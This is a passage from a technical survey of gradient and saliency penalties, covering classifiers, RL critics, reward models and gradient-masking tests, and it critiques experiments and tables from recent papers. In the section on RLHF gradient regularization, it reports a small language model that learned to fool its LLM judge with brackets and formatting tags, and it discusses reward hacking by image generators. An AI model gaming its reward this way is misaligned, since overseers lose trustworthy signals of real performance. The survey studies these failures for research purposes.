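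The proof also relies on a limit on the slope, δₘₐₓfₘₐₓ/θ², that does not always hold. For example, if two training points have the same x₁ but lie at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1, with outputs −1 and 1, the slope between them must average 1. With a length scale of 10, the limit is 0.01. The output depends on x₂ in this example, but the proof does not exclude such cases at that step.

These objections do not apply to a simpler argument. If the loss is low at every allowed value of the irrelevant feature, the output is always close to the correct one, so varying the feature cannot change it much. The experiments support this better than the theorem does.

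### Decoys, leaves and skin lesions

All the methods did equally well on the original Decoy-MNIST, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version. In each training image, the digit fills one half and a colored decoy that identifies the digit fills the other. The two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the decoy corresponds to a different digit, so a network that relies on it gives wrong answers.

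The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. Ordinary networks use clues from the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the test images have a uniform background. The third dataset contains images of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, have a colored patch beside them.

The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, averaged over three training runs. The groups are the digits for Decoy-MNIST and the two classes for the plants. For the skin lesions, they are cancers, harmless lesions with a patch, and harmless lesions without one. Interval bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs.

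| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Saliency penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise on marked features | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD on marked features | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds on marked features | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and saliency penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and saliency penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

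The saliency penalty improved performance on the worst group in all three datasets. On the skin lesions, however, the 4.3-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs. The 46.2 percent on Decoy-MNIST may also be unusually high, because a separate set of runs with penalty weights from 5 to 1,000 gave only 21.5 to 36.2 percent.

Combining PGD with the penalty worked far better than either alone on Decoy-MNIST. On the plant data it was slightly worse than PGD alone, though by less than the variation between runs.

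In a further test on the plants, Heo and colleagues added random noise to the background at three strengths. With the weakest noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1 percent for the penalty alone and 67.2 percent for the penalty with PGD. With the strongest, it was 34.8 percent for the penalty alone and 50.8 percent with PGD. The penalty alone was about as good as the combination against small changes to the background but much worse against large ones, as one would expect of a method that controls the slope only at the data points.

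The penalty raised accuracy on harmless skin lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 percent.

Training on perturbations did not fully remove the dependence on the patch either. Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with an average color and retested the same harmless lesions. Accuracy fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent for the PGD-trained network and from 98.5 to 81.6 percent for the network trained with interval bounds. These results varied widely between runs, and there is no corresponding figure for the penalty alone.

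### A tiny gradient that was still relatively large

To understand the Decoy-MNIST results, Heo and colleagues measured the input gradients of two of the networks on training images. They report the median length of the gradient over the decoy half and the median ratio of that length to the length over the digit half.

| Training | Gradient on the decoy | Decoy gradient relative to digit gradient |
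|---|---|---|
| Saliency penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The first network satisfies the penalty almost perfectly, since its decoy gradient is about 3,000 times smaller than the other network's. Relative to its sensitivity to the digit, however, it is five times more sensitive to the decoy than the other network is. Dividing the first column by the second gives a digit gradient of roughly 0.009 for the penalized network and 134 for the other. The penalty had therefore made the network less sensitive to everything, which accounts for part of the low penalty.

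A network can shrink its logit gradients without changing any of its decisions by scaling down all its logits. The cross-entropy loss discourages this because it is lower when correct answers are more confident, but a heavily weighted gradient penalty can outweigh it. Heo and colleagues call this effect over-smoothing.

The network satisfied the penalty in a partly superficial way. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 10.5 to 46.2 percent, but this is a much smaller change in behavior than a decoy gradient of 0.0023 would suggest. The paper does not give the same measurements for the ordinary network, so one can't tell how much the ratio improved.

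### Many weak clues can defeat random perturbations

Perturbation methods have a weakness of their own, which Heo and colleagues illustrate with linear regression. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the correct output y exactly in the training data. One relevant feature equals y plus random noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, to discourage the model from using them. According to their Proposition 1, the fitted weights are

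1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature, and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

With D = 100 and K = 10, each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.009, but together they have 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the relevant feature. The noise doesn't stop the model from using the irrelevant features because it averages out across them. The mean of 100 noisy copies of y has a noise variance of 0.01, so it predicts y better than the relevant feature, whose noise variance is 0.1. With one irrelevant feature, the relevant one would have a weight of 0.91.

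The proof sets the variance of the added noise to 1 and treats this as making no difference, but it does. With variance σ², the relevant feature's weight is K/(K + D/σ²), so a variance of 100 would raise it from 0.09 to 0.91. (The proof also prints D + K where its own definition gives 1/(D + K), a slip that does not affect the weights.)

In this linear model, a saliency penalty has exactly the same effect as more noise. Noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared irrelevant weights to the average squared error, which is a saliency penalty with λ = σ². Noise of variance 1 plus a penalty with λ = 99 is therefore equivalent to noise of variance 100. For images, the penalty is easier to strengthen than the noise, because noise that strong would overwhelm the pixel values.

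The proposition covers random noise, not PGD. In a linear model, a perfect search for the worst perturbation would not have this weakness, because it would move all 100 irrelevant features in the same direction. Moving each by 1 changes the prediction by 0.91, whereas independent noise typically changes it by about 0.09. But PGD searches imperfectly in a deep network, and Heo and colleagues expect it to do worse as the number of irrelevant features grows.

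This may explain why the combination did so well on Decoy-MNIST, where half of the image is irrelevant and every pixel in that half reveals the digit. PGD penalizes the network's response at some distance from the data, which the saliency penalty does not measure. The saliency penalty covers all the marked pixels at once, so it still increases when the network depends only slightly on each of many pixels.

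Weakening either part removed most of the benefit. When Heo and colleagues cut the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.0001, the combination's worst-group accuracy fell from 95.8 to 57.2 percent. When they instead cut the size of PGD's perturbations from 3 to 0.1, the accuracy fell to 30.0 percent.

### Penalizing the slope across a neighborhood

A more direct remedy is to penalize the marked features' gradient at other values of those features as well as at the training example. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replace the usual penalty with

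λ max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where the mask m restricts the change ξ to the marked features. Finding the true maximum is not feasible for a deep network, so they try random sampling, a search similar to PGD, and a guaranteed upper limit from interval bounds.

If the marked gradient is at most δ* throughout the neighborhood, the output can change by at most δ*ε there. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, δ*ε(1 + ε/2), which they derive from the claim that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivatives. The method does not need this claim, which is false. The sine staircase, for example, has a slope of at most 2 but a curvature of up to 2π.

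The table gives their worst-group accuracies. They used the original Decoy-MNIST, with a small square in the corner.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Saliency penalty at the example | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Neighborhood penalty, random samples | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Neighborhood penalty, search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
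| Neighborhood penalty, guaranteed limit | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The plain saliency penalty again helped on every dataset, and the neighborhood versions helped more. Results on plants varied widely for some methods, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for the plain penalty.

The penalty also helped a language model. Ghitu and colleagues added the word "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" to every negative one, then placed one of the two words at random in each test review. An ordinarily trained BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1 percent. The plain penalty raised it to 64.7 percent, and the neighborhood version with a search to 83.0 percent.

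The skin lesion results showed signs of the same general shrinkage that Heo and colleagues found. Ghitu and colleagues computed how much the input gradient could vary when the marked or the unmarked features change. The plain penalty reduced this by a factor of more than 200 for both sets, and average accuracy fell from 82.0 to 72.5 percent.

### How much of the credit belongs to weight decay

An appendix to the same paper complicates these results. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that came with masks, expecting accuracy to fall as masks became scarcer. On Decoy-MNIST, accuracy hardly changed for every method except the one with a guaranteed limit. It did drop when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suggest that in many earlier studies, weight decay may have been the main reason networks relied less on irrelevant features, or at least a necessary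 one.

This fits the toy example, where the saliency penalty worked only with strong weight decay. Comparing a penalized network with an ordinary one can therefore overstate the penalty's effect. Ghitu and colleagues trained their ordinary networks without regularization, so part of the rise from 22.4 to 85.4 percent on Decoy-MNIST may come from weight decay. On a harder dataset of skin images with added decoys, accuracy fell somewhat for most methods when fewer images had masks.

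Mask quality mattered too. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also suppressed useful features. Ghitu and colleagues add that a network that stops using one misleading feature may rely more on another that nobody has marked.

### Better maps without better predictions

If a better saliency map meant that a network had stopped relying on the misleading features, networks with better maps should also do better when those features change. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using several methods, including two saliency penalties. In one task, a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a small box in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. Networks with better maps did generalize better on this task. Training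 with the saliency penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but it was unstable and never reached the best accuracy.

The relationship did not carry over to real medical images. In these experiments, a disease was linked to the hospital or the angle of the image in the training data, and this link changed in the test data. The methods improved accuracy under this change, but Viviano and colleagues found no strong correspondence between how well a network generalized and how closely its saliency map matched the regions experts had marked. They suggest that poor generalization may not always come from a particular part of the image. A different hospital's equipment, for example, might alter the whole image, including the part that shows the disease.

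The opposite mismatch occurred in the task with crosses. One network trained only on images in which the pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled, so it could not learn to use the box. It generalized well, yet its saliency map still highlighted the box.

The most detailed recent test is by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three misleading clues: a colored square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The clue was correct in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images and random in the test images. They compared penalties on the saliency map with a simple alternative, training on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing.

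The saliency penalties raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone improved the saliency maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It helped most with the square and with strongly misleading backgrounds, which can be cut out of the image, and less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

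Dembinsky and colleagues also showed each network the clothing without the clue and the clue without the clothing. These extra images produced the most reliable shift towards relying on the clothing, while the saliency penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. The penalties used plain gradients, but they also improved other gradient-based maps, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Maps made by covering or altering parts of the image improved less, which suggests that the gradients had changed more than the networks' responses to finite changes in the image.

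Smaller gradients overall cannot explain this result, because Dembinsky and colleagues scaled each saliency map to a fixed total before applying the penalty. A network could still lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to small changes in the background of the training images, or more sensitive to small changes in the clothing.

The result is less decisive about how well saliency penalties can work. The largest penalty weight tested was 1, and the penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, so a larger weight might have changed the predictions more. However, the saliency maps had already shifted at the smallest weights and changed little at larger ones.

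## Gradient penalties on critics and reward models

Critics and reward models score the outputs of another system, such as an image generator or robot controller, which can learn by following the gradient of the score to change its outputs in whatever direction raises it. A penalty on that gradient is meant to stop the system from exploiting steep errors in the score. If the penalty lowers the slope only at the critic's or reward model's own training examples, the system can still reach bad outputs with high scores.

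### How an evaluator's gradient trains another system

In reinforcement learning, a critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A second network, the actor μ, chooses the action. Its weights θ follow the deterministic policy gradient

∇_θ J = E[∇_θ μ_θ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a)], with a = μ_θ(s)

where J is the expected reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the formula as a product of two changes: how the action changes with the weights, and how the expected reward changes with the action. Suppose the actor is a = θs, with s = 2 and θ = 0.5, so the action is 1. If the critic's slope at that action is 3, raising θ by 0.01 raises the action by 0.02 and the predicted reward by 0.06. The update depends on the critic's slope at the chosen action and not on its value there.

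Image generators can learn in a similar way. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps, and a reward model trained on human judgments scores the result. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, describe four methods that carry the gradient of this score back into the generator's weights:

- DRaFT backpropagates through only the last few steps, often just one.
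- AlignProp chooses the number of steps at random.
- ReFL stops partway, estimates the finished image in one jump and scores the estimate.
- DRTune takes the same shortcut and computes gradients at a tenth of the steps.

In all four, the reward model's input gradient determines how the images change.

An attack on a classifier usually stays within a fixed distance of the original image. Training a generator against a reward model has no such limit, and thousands of small updates can move the generator's images far from the reward model's training images. The total change in score is the integral of the score's gradient along that path, and a penalty applied at the training images constrains the gradient on little of it. A critic can correct some of its errors because it keeps learning from the results of the actor's new actions. A reward model often stays fixed while the generator trains,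 so the generator can keep exploiting its errors.

### A small slope can still point the wrong way

Dividing a reward by 10 makes its gradient ten times smaller everywhere, but the same output still has the highest score. Plain gradient ascent would climb more slowly, but many optimizers adjust the step to the typical size of the gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, so the smaller reward would move the weights almost as far. Kim and Sim used a version of Adam in all their experiments.

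The reward's scale matters when the objective has a second term. If a penalty keeps the generator close to its original version, dividing the reward by 10 has the same effect as making that penalty ten times stronger. This may reduce exploitation, but adjusting the penalty's weight could achieve the same result.

The evaluator's training also limits how far it can shrink its scores. Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the first and second outputs and σ is the logistic function. With a difference of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.05 if people do prefer the first. Dividing both scores by 10 lowers the probability to 0.57 and raises the loss to 0.55. Only a strong gradient penalty would outweigh this increase. A critic can shrink its values even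 less, because they must match the scale of the actual rewards.

An evaluator whose slope is bounded everywhere can still lead the learner away from the best output. Let x be the color saturation of an image, and suppose people's true preference is 1 − |x − 1|, which peaks at x = 1. The reward model is trained on two ratings, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The function r(x) = x fits both ratings, and its slope of 1 is no steeper than the true preference. But beyond x = 1, its gradient points away from the optimum. At x = 5 the reward is 5, while the true preference is −3.

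Limiting the slope still slows the growth of errors, which helps a learner that stays near the data, but it does not determine whether the slope has the right sign. If the evaluator and the true preference both have a Lipschitz constant of at most K and agree at some data point, they can differ by at most 2Kd at a distance d from it. At x = 5, four units from the nearest rating, the difference is 8, the maximum this bound allows.

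A penalty at the data points alone does not even provide this limit. The staircase x − sin(2πx)/(2π) also fits both ratings, and its slope is zero at both data points. At x = 1.05 its slope is about 0.05, so plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 would move only about 0.005. But an optimizer that moves a fixed 0.1 uphill each step would reach 5.05 after forty steps, as it would on the line.

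### Gradient penalties on learned rewards

Researchers have used gradient penalties on evaluators for years in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, an agent tries to copy an expert while a second network learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's. The second network's output serves as the agent's reward. If the network can tell their actions apart too easily, the reward gives the agent little useful guidance.

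*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports experiments in which the method did not learn at all without a limit on the reward's slope. Agents also performed better when their rewards satisfied the limit more consistently.

Part of the explanation is that the critic adds up rewards over time, so their slopes can compound. Suppose the reward has a Lipschitz constant of K and the distance between two nearby trajectories grows by a factor L at each step. If future rewards count γ times as much with each step, the critic's slope can be as large as

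K(1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = K/(1 − γL)

With K = 1, L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 100. If L rises to 1.02, γL exceeds 1 and the sum diverges. A critic can therefore have a very large gradient even when the reward's gradient is small.

The same paper discusses a later study of more than 500,000 agents, which confirmed that gradient penalties help but found that dropout and weight decay often work just as well. The paper responds that these methods also limit the network's slope indirectly. That may be true, but they also reduce overfitting in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the smaller slope causes the improvement. The results also concern how well agents imitate, and a penalty could improve imitation without making the reward accurate far from the data.

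### Critics with irregular action gradients

A critic can estimate values well and still have a poor action gradient, which is the slope of its value estimate with respect to the action. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, point out that critics are usually trained to reduce errors in their values, which doesn't directly constrain this gradient. Their example has one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action lies in a narrow interval around 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so it gives the actor no direction, and the critic they trained had irregular gradients across the range of actions.

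Their remedy uses the critic's values at a distance instead of its slope. If w is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size, the slope of the smoothed function is

∇f_σ(a) = E[f(a + σw) w]/σ

For an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 and σ = 0.2, the smoothed slope at a = 0.3 is about 0.59, which correctly points towards 0.5. Na and Lee also add noise to the actions used in the critic's training targets, so the critic learns the values of a smoothed problem.

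The table compares this method, Soft DDPG, with DDPG, a standard algorithm that follows the critic's action gradient. It gives average rewards over five runs on simulated control tasks. One version of each task has a modified reward that changes in jumps.

| Task | Jumps, DDPG | Jumps, Soft DDPG | Ordinary, DDPG | Ordinary, Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 | 272 | 1,704 | 3,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,599 | 1,698 | 4,276 | 189 |
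| Hopper | 15 | 22 | 1,244 | 884 |
| Walker2d | 13 | 80 | 2,218 | 1,650 |
| Humanoid | 580 | 144 | 2,496 | 438 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 10,275 | 10,383 | 893 | 858 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 14,679 | 19,284 | 280 | 9,343 |

Smoothing helped on six of the seven tasks with jumps in the reward, though the gain on HalfCheetah is well within the variation between runs. With ordinary rewards, smoothing did worse on five tasks and lost most of the reward on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Na and Lee's description of these results as competitive is too favorable.

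Other researchers have tried to give the actor a better direction. In *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) replace the critic's derivative with an estimate from its values at two nearby actions, and report that this often beats the leading methods. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* instead uses a model of the environment to train the critic's action gradient directly.

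Measuring the slope over a longer distance removes small irregularities, but it cannot correct a critic whose values are wrong. In the color saturation example, smoothing r(x) = x by any amount leaves the slope at 1, so it still points away from the optimum. Training the gradient to be correct could fix this, but only where there is information about how the true reward changes.

### When a penalty on the critic did not steady the controller

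Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) tested a gradient penalty on a critic directly in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*. They wanted to stop controllers from making rapid, jerky movements, which wear out real machines. They argue that these movements occur because the critic's action gradient changes too much from one state to the next.

A critic with one state variable and one action shows why. Let

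Q(s, a) = Msa − μa²/2

The best action is a = Ms/μ, where s is the state, M is how fast the action gradient changes with the state, and μ is how sharply the critic's value peaks at the best action. With M = 10 and μ = 1, changing the state by 0.1 changes the best action by 1. Dividing the critic by 10 changes M to 1 and μ to 0.1. Every slope is then ten times smaller, but the best action in each state is the same, so the controller is just as jerky. The critic's slope with respect to the action is already zero at the best action, so a penalty on that slope has nothing to reduce there.

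For general critics, Lee and colleagues prove that the best action changes by at most M/μ per unit of change in the state, where M is now an upper bound and μ a lower bound. The proof assumes the critic has a proper peak at the best action. In five of their six tasks, ordinary critics curved downwards in every action direction at just 14 to 47 percent of the states checked, so the result is only a guide.

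The paper's method, PAVE, adds three terms to the critic's training. The first penalizes differences in the action gradient between a state and a noisy copy of it, and the second penalizes differences between consecutive states. A critic could lower both penalties by becoming flat, so the third term requires a minimum downward curvature. The table compares PAVE with a penalty on the squared length of the action gradient and with spectral normalization, which limits the critic's slope everywhere by rescaling its weights. Higher jerkiness scores mean rougher movement.

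| Critic | LunarLander, jerkiness | LunarLander, reward | Walker, jerkiness | Walker, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 228 | 1.99 | 4,834 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.01 | 2.12 | 196 | 1.66 | 5,012 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 2.18 | 203 | 1.96 | 4,990 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 3.30 | 180 | 2.28 | 4,142 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 10 | not reported | not reported | 0.49 | 484 |
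| Spectral normalization | 0.00 | −970 | 0.00 | 14 |
| PAVE | 0.54 | 264 | 1.27 | 5,563 |

On LunarLander, the gradient penalty made movement rougher at every weight reported. On Walker, small weights helped a little, and the largest weight made movement smooth only because the controller had stopped performing the task. Spectral normalization failed completely. A critic has to represent large differences in reward, and a strict limit on its slope probably prevented this.

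This looks like superficial satisfaction, but the evidence is incomplete because Lee and colleagues do not report how much the penalty reduced the action gradient itself. They report that the largest value of M on LunarLander fell only from 990 to 882, compared with 151 under PAVE, and that the critic's curvature hardly changed. The penalty may have made the gradient smaller without making it steadier, or it may have had little effect on the gradient.

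PAVE also made the gradient's direction steadier. Lee and colleagues measured how often the action gradients at consecutive time steps pointed in broadly opposite directions. With PAVE, this rate fell from 25.4 to 2.3 percent on Pendulum and from 9.0 to 1.4 percent on Walker, but only from 35.5 to 33.3 percent on Ant. A steady direction can still be wrong, as with r(x) = x, whose gradient always points the same way. The rewards are better evidence that the direction was useful. PAVE improved or roughly maintained them on five of the six tasks, though when trained with SAC, a different algorithm, it did not have the best reward on most tasks.

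Chen and colleagues had more success with a penalty on the critic, but their robot controller learns with PPO, which does not follow the critic's action gradient. They penalized the critic's gradient with respect to the state and searched around each state for the one with the lowest value, to prepare the controller for the worst case. An earlier method had estimated that lowest value from the gradient at a single point, as V(s) − ε‖∇V(s)‖₁. This estimate can be far off when the critic is curved, so they used ten steps of PGD instead.

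They then tested the controllers in 121 versions of each simulated task, scaling mass and friction by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. On Ant, adding the penalty to the search gave higher rewards over a wide range of these conditions. On Cartpole, a simpler balancing task, the search did about as well without it. Because the tests changed the physics by finite amounts, they show a real improvement in the Ant controller, but they do not measure whether the critic became less sensitive to finite changes.

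### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim studied reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without producing better images. They hypothesize that a reward model is least reliable where its score changes sharply with the image. Their measure of sharpness is the average of

r(x) − r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

which is the drop in reward after a single step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to raise the score from a reward model called HPSv2. Throughout training, they measured HPSv2's sharpness on the generated images and used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, to stand in for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

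A reward model with masked gradients could appear flat on this measure if its gradient points the wrong way. A small gradient alone does not hide a steep drop, because the step has a fixed length. One example is the ripple that sent single-step attacks on a classifier in the wrong direction, r(t) = t − 0.1 sin(20t), with t = 0 as the starting image and ρ = 1. The slope at the start is −1, so the step goes to t = 1, where the reward is 0.91 higher. The measured drop is therefore −0.91, while the largest drop within the same distance is 0.98. Goodfellow showed that CLEVER has the same weakness.

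A search with several steps would make this less likely. In a footnote, Kim and Sim say they chose a single step because it correlated best with how well the reward model generalizes. Choosing a measure for its correlation tends to inflate that correlation. It is also puzzling that a more thorough search for the largest drop predicts preference less well, if sharpness is what makes the reward model unreliable.

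The correlations are also hard to interpret because they come from successive stages of training with a single reward model. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. HPSv2's weights were fixed, so its measured sharpness changed only because the generator produced different images. The result suggests that hacked images lie in sharp regions of HPSv2, but Kim and Sim did not compare reward models of different sharpness, so they did not show that a flatter one would agree better with people.

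The models that stand in for human preference also have weaknesses. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs, and the other did not. HPS scored the better image higher in 53 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did so in 68 percent, counting ties as half. A generator trained on HPSv2 could therefore produce defects that ImageReward also misses. They did not include PickScore in this test.

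To reduce reward hacking, Kim and Sim leave the reward model unchanged but compute its gradient after shifting the image slightly in a direction that lowers the reward. They also perturb the generator's weights in a similar way. The table shows the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using HPSv2's benchmark prompts.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
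| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, perturbed | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, perturbed | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised the reward it was trained on but lowered PickScore, a sign of reward hacking. With the perturbations, all three scores rose considerably. The trained reward rose too, so part of the gain may come from more effective optimization rather than less hacking. ReFL, which already worked well, improved much less.

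The perturbations may not work as the theory suggests. Perturbing only the generator's weights helped AlignProp slightly more than perturbing only the image. The best value of ρ, the perturbation's length, was 0.01. If the formula applies to the pixels as printed, that length is spread over almost 800,000 values in a 512 by 512 color image, so each value changes by about 0.00001 on average. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. Such a small step would reveal almost nothing about how the reward responds to visible changes.

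Seventeen people also compared images from the different methods. Kim and Sim consider this comparison too small for definite conclusions and treat it as supporting evidence. Their results reasonably support using perturbed gradients in practice, but they did not test a penalty on the reward model's input gradient.

### Penalties on the learner's own gradient

Despite its name, the penalty that Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose applies to a different gradient. They train a language model with weights φ to maximize

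E[R(s, a)] − γ‖∇_φ J‖²

where R is the reward for reply a to prompt s, and J is the average reward. The penalized gradient is taken with respect to the language model's weights, while an input-gradient penalty concerns how the reward changes with the reply. Their training method, like most methods for language models, does not use the reward model's input gradient. It samples several replies, scores them and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

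The two gradients are related but can differ greatly. If every sampled reply gets a score of 5, none differs from the average and the estimated weight gradient is zero, however sensitive the reward model is to small changes in the text. The estimate would still be zero if all the replies got that score by exploiting the same flaw in the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer flat regions. If the true reward changes slowly between similar replies, a reward model that gives two similar replies very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. More such pairs mean a larger error, but having few of them does not guarantee a small error, since a reward model can be flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not see this in their experiments. Their proof that flatness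 in the weights leads to flatness in the outputs also assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete.

These experiments are stronger evidence about reward hacking than those with image generators, because some of them measured true performance. Researchers trained language models to solve school mathematics problems, using another language model as the judge, and checked the final answers separately. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5 percent. It fell to 1.9 percent after training without regularization, but rose to 55.5 percent with a penalty for departing from the original model and to 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty. A smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the weight gradient grew as this hacking began.

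These results support limiting the learner's gradient with respect to its weights, but not penalizing the evaluator's input gradient, which the method never computes. Hong and colleagues also found reward hacking in image generators trained by reinforcement learning, which generally uses the reward's values instead of its gradient. Smaller input gradients alone would not stop such learners from hacking the reward if the images were still ranked in the same order.

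### No direct demonstration of masking in evaluators

No published study seems to have shown gradient masking directly in a regularized critic or reward model. The concern is an inference from classifiers, and the reasons for it vary in strength.

Critics and reward models are neural networks, so a staircase or a fast ripple in their output can distort their gradients, as it can in a classifier. The danger is that the local gradient may not reveal a route to bad outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

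Some of the easier ways to hide sensitivity in a classifier are impossible or less likely in critics and reward models, however. Most of these models have a single output, which rules out a softmax shift. Saturation is less likely because a critic has no softmax and a reward model normally supplies its score before the logistic function, so greater confidence makes the gradient larger. Evaluators that use a probability as the reward can still saturate. For example, Hong and colleagues built one that scores an image by the probability that it has no defects, and the slope of that score is nearly zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

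The experiments with classifiers also suggest that a gradient-norm penalty usually does not mask gradients, while training against single-step attacks often does. An evaluator may also learn to mask its gradients if it is repeatedly retrained on the outputs of a learner that follows them, as in a generative adversarial network. It could lower its loss by sending the learner in a harmless direction instead of scoring the learner's outputs correctly. This is speculation, but it suggests that retrained evaluators deserve more attention than fixed ones.

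Direct evidence of masking would require a search that does not use the evaluator's gradients. If this search found many more high-scoring bad outputs than gradient ascent did, and the difference was much larger with the penalty than without it, the penalty would have caused masking. A generator trained on masked gradients might never find these outputs, but someone who uses the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring image from thousands could still select one.

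## Tests and training methods that use finite perturbations

A search that ignores gradients is the basic test for masking in classifiers, and it could also expose masking in a reward model. Researchers combine it with other comparisons between attacks, all of which measure how a network responds at some distance from the image. Several training methods also measure this response, and a few guarantee it over a whole region.

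### Three comparisons between attacks

An attacker who can compute a network's gradients can also use any attack that doesn't need them. With similar amounts of computation, a search that uses only the network's outputs should therefore find fewer adversarial examples than a gradient search. If it finds more, the gradients are a poor guide to where adversarial examples are.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples transferred from another model. That model's gradients only roughly match this network's, so examples made with them should fool the network less often than examples made with its own. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that a network trained with its new defense classified between 82 and 92 percent of transferred examples correctly, more than under direct attack. This is weak evidence against masking, since transferred examples often fail because the two models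 differ.

The third comparison increases the allowed distance. With no limit, an attacker can turn every pixel the same gray, and no classifier can recover the original label from that image. So if accuracy stays high at every distance, the attack is failing to find inputs that the network misclassifies.

A common gradient-free search is SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It picks a random vector Δ of plus and minus ones and estimates the slope from two values of the loss:

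ĝ = Δ [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / (2α)

It averages this over many random vectors and then takes a step as PGD does. The distance α can change the sign of the estimate. For the rippled loss 1 + t − 0.1 sin(20t), the true slope at t = 0 is −1, which has the wrong sign. The estimate is 1.38 with α = 0.2, which has the right sign, but −0.68 with α = 0.05.

Gomes ran these comparisons on the 25 CIFAR-10 networks used to test the masking scores. The table gives accuracy for five of them. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training.

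| Training | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, PGD | 29.5% | 39.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Penalty on the logit gradients | 13.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Clipped weight updates | 11.5% | 41.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

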